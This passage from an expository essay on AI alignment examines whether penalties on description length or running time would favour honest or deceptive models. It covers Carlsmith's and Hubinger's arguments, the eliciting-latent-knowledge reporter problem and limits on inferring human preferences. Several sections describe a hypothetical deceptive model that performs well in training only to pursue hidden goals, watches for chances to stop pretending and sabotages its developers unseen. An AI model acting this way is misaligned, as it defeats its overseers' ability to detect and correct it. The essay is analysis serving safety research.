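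A practical penalty probably couldn't detect a 50-bit advantage for either model, because much larger errors could easily hide it. In a network with a trillion weights, an error of one millionth of a bit per weight adds up to a million bits. The codes for large networks described earlier have much larger errors than that, and training in the parity experiment stopped at least 2.8 million bits above the minimum.

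The comparison also assumes that the models differ only in their goals. Carlsmith points out that deceptive reasoning might need its own parameters, in which case the honest model could be simpler. He also doubts a prediction that seems to follow from the simplicity argument. If training selected strongly for simple goals and nothing else mattered, it should produce a model with the simplest possible long-term goal, perhaps maximising hydrogen, even if its training was entirely about gold coins.

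### Charging for time as well

A deceptive model has more to compute than an honest one. According to Carlsmith, it has to conclude that doing well in training serves its goal, and it has to keep checking whether it can safely stop pretending. If it also sabotages its developers' work in the meantime, it has to avoid getting caught. Setting traps for the model makes the checking harder. A penalty on running time would count all this work against the deceptive model, which is the main reason AI safety researchers are interested in the speed prior.

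Carlsmith makes a rough estimate for a network with 1,000 layers that takes fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If deciding to play along takes ten steps, that decision uses about 0.1% of the available computation. The simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the parameters, so he guesses that the extra time outweighs the saving in length. He calls the calculation "very initial and hazy".

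Comparing percentages treats 1% of the steps as equivalent to 1% of the parameters. An explicit penalty would have to specify how many bits each step counts for, and the result depends on that number. Suppose an honest model takes 50 more bits to describe than a deceptive one but runs for 10,000 steps per input, while the deceptive one runs for 10,010. The table leaves out the bits that the two descriptions share.

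| Penalty | Honest model | Deceptive model | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 50 | 0 | Deceptive |
| Length + log₂(steps) | 63.288 | 13.289 | Deceptive |
| Length + 1 bit per step | 10,050 | 10,010 | Deceptive |
| Length + 10 bits per step | 100,050 | 100,100 | Honest |

Levin's Kt, in the second row, penalizes running time so lightly that the deceptive model would have to run about 2^50 times as long as the honest one for their scores to be equal. The speed prior has the same weakness.

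With a fixed penalty per step, the honest model scores better once the penalty exceeds 5 bits. But the penalty also applies to useful reasoning, so at 5 bits per step, a 1,000-step calculation has to save at least 5,000 bits of code or loss to be worth including. The penalty needed would be just over 0.7 bits per step if the simpler goal saved only 7 bits, and just over 100,000 bits per step if it saved a million.

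The ten extra steps might also add nothing to the running time. A network could do them in parallel with its other work, or store the conclusion that it should do well in training instead of deriving it each time. A network with a fixed number of layers uses all of them on every input, so extra reasoning adds no time as long as there are enough layers for it. Hubinger suggests that a penalty on average time might discourage deception on easy inputs, where a direct answer is quicker. On inputs that require long reasoning anyway, deception could still be the easiest solution to find.

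### Lookup tables and fast learners

A penalty on time alone would favour a lookup table of the training answers, since finding a stored answer can be quicker than working it out. According to Hubinger, almost every prior designed to prevent deception ends up favouring something like a lookup table. Adding a penalty on length helps, because a table grows with the data. In the earlier example with 1,000 labels, the table took 880 bits more than the exact rule. But with a time penalty of 5 bits per step, the table would still have the lower score if the rule took over 176 more steps than the table.

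Hubinger also argues that penalising time would make models worse at their tasks, because allowing them more computation lets training find simpler algorithms that generalise better. The evidence comes from networks of different sizes trained to translate text. The smallest networks that fitted the training data perfectly had the highest loss on new data, and larger ones did better, a pattern known as double descent. This is weak evidence about time, because a network with fewer parameters is also shorter to write down, so the same result could count against a crude length penalty.

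An earlier post, *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (Hubinger, 2019), argues that the fastest solution to a task might itself be a learner, where speed is measured by the size of a Boolean circuit. Suppose that the smallest circuit for some collection of tasks trains a new model for each task, and that one of these models is deceptive. We can combine the collection into a single task that begins by drawing one of the original tasks at random. The same circuit is the smallest for the combined task, so it still produces the deceptive model. The size penalty applies only to the learner, so the models it trains need not be fast.

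The proof is short because its assumptions already contain most of its conclusion. One comment on Hubinger's post is that the proof never uses any property of deception, so the same reasoning would apply to any other behaviour. Another is that the smallest circuit might not learn at all, since it could contain good rules for each task from the start. Hubinger replies that with enough different tasks, storing the answers takes more gates than learning them. That is plausible for very broad training, but it doesn't show that the learner would produce a deceptive model.

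### What the experiments measure

The evidence for these arguments comes from experiments on how networks generalise, not on whether they deceive. Hubinger cites grokking and the work of Mingard and colleagues, both discussed earlier, as signs that training tends towards simple solutions whatever path it takes. But when researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT several times on the same data, the models sometimes generalised very differently, which suggests that the path matters. If so, the order in which a model acquires its abilities could matter more than the length of its final description. Hubinger expects deception either way, because turning an existing goal into a long-term one may be a small change that greatly improves performance in training.

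Carlsmith's figures for concepts and steps are illustrations, not measurements. He thinks the saving in length and the extra time could both be too small to matter compared with ordinary choices, such as when to stop training. Neither he nor Hubinger reports an experiment that adds a complexity or time penalty and then counts deceptive models. None of the experiments from 2025 and 2026 described in earlier sections measured deception either.

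### Getting a model to report what it knows

A penalty might also help select an honest source of information about another model. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A second network, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on cases where they know the answer.

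Two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. A direct translator finds the part of the predictor that represents the diamond and reports what it finds. A human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe. If a thief takes the diamond and makes the video show it still in place, the translator reports the theft, while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

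A complexity penalty favours the translator only if it is shorter than the simulator, which has to contain a whole model of human beliefs. The length of that model doesn't depend on the predictor, but the translator may get longer as the predictor becomes more sophisticated. If the predictor represents the room only in terms of atoms or fields, for example, the translator has to define a person in those terms to report how many people are present. If the human model takes a billion bits and the translation takes two billion, the penalty selects the simulator. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the physics example is not very realistic and that the translator couldn't keep getting longer indefinitely, but they think translation may already be complicated for existing networks.

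*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers a time penalty more promising than a complexity penalty. The simulator has to reason through its entire model of a person to answer a single question, while the translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. The translator's advantage could grow with the size of the predictor. It disappears if the training questions are easy for the simulated person, because the simulator's running time is fixed while the translator may have to examine more of the predictor as it grows. Very hard questions don't necessarily help, because neither the simulator nor the translator could answer some of them, such as what an encrypted message says.

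Other penalties have similar problems. One proposal charges the reporter for all the computation needed to produce the parts of the predictor that it reads. This should favor the translator, because the predictor computes that a theft will happen before it computes what the camera will show. But suppose a thief tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody can find out. The predictor may then compute that people will believe the diamond is safe before it computes whether the thief takes it. A reporter that reads only up to that point is charged for less computation but gives the wrong answer.

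Another proposal favours reporters that work with only one predictor, since a translator depends on the details of the predictor it reads. A simulator could get around this by storing a description of the predictor and giving nonsense answers when paired with a different one. Storing that description adds few bits if the predictor is large but has a short description, as a simulation of simple physical laws might.

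Combining penalties on length and time doesn't remove the difficulty. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to the 2021 report, discusses cases in which the simulator is both much simpler and much faster than the translator, so the combined penalty would still favor the simulator. These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues look for a method that works however training shapes the predictor, so a single conceivable failure is enough to reject a proposal. They didn't train reporters to measure how often the failures occur.

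### Simplicity and human preferences

A different safety proposal is to infer people's preferences from their behavior and have an AI system pursue them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a simplicity penalty can't be relied on to find the right preferences, even if we know exactly what a person would do in every situation.

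A person can be modelled as a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. If the person's complete behaviour is π, any pair with p(R) = π explains it. Every reward function belongs to some such pair, since we can always choose a planner that ignores the reward and produces π.

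If a woman takes an umbrella whenever it rains, the natural explanation is that she wants to stay dry and chooses sensibly. But she might want to get wet and always choose the worst action for that purpose. She might want nothing and follow a fixed rule. Or she might value doing exactly what she does, and succeed perfectly. All four explanations fit everything she will ever do, but an AI system that accepted the second would try to get her wet, believing that was what she wanted.

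The proof that simplicity doesn't rule out the strange explanations uses Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose the simplest pair of planner and reward that produces the behaviour π takes a million bits. A program can run that planner on that reward to get π, then pair π with a reward of zero everywhere. If the extra instruction takes 100 bits, the "wants nothing" explanation takes at most 1,000,100 bits. The "values whatever she does" explanation has a similar limit. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner's response to it also takes only a few bits and leaves the behaviour unchanged, so a person's true preferences and their exact opposite have nearly the same complexity.

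These results depend on using a language whose basic operations are short. They also allow for a constant difference, which may matter. In the example, 100 bits is a tiny fraction of a million, but the universal prior turns it into a factor of 2^100 in probability. If the true pair were the simplest, the prior could still strongly favour it over the explanations built from it. But it might favour the true reward over its opposite by only a few bits, and another language could reverse that preference.

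Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need to show that the true pair is not the simplest, which they conjecture and support with informal arguments. A full account of human biases has to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate and for wine. People from different cultures disagree about which behaviour is irrational, and nobody has found a simple method for separating preferences from mistakes. These points show that the true pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the shortest program for the behaviour, which is also complex. If people act by pursuing goals imperfectly, describing those goals and imperfections might be the shortest way to generate the behaviour.

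One might also object that the same argument would rule out using simplicity in science. Any history of the universe has a strange explanation in which the only law of nature is that exactly those events occur, yet scientists use simplicity successfully. Armstrong answers in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* that two physical theories with identical predictions are equally useful for prediction, so it doesn't matter which one we choose. The choice does matter for preferences, because the AI system acts on the reward function and not just on predictions of behaviour.

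Penalizing running time as well as program length, as Kt does, doesn't solve the problem. A planner that ignores its reward takes about as long to run as the behaviour itself, so the explanation that the agent wants nothing also has a near-minimal Kt. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the standard examples, but we could then use one strange explanation in some situations and another in the rest.

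Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the method needs assumptions about what counts as a preference or a mistake, and that behaviour alone can't supply them. These assumptions could come from the process that produces the behaviour. They imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet. She may want to win the money or to lose it to Bob to flatter him, and in this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites. If she estimates her chance of winning and calls when it is above one half, she seems to want the money. If she calls when it is below one half, she seems to want Bob to win. Telling these apart requires knowing which part of her decision procedure represents her chance of winning, and the variables in a human brain aren't labelled.
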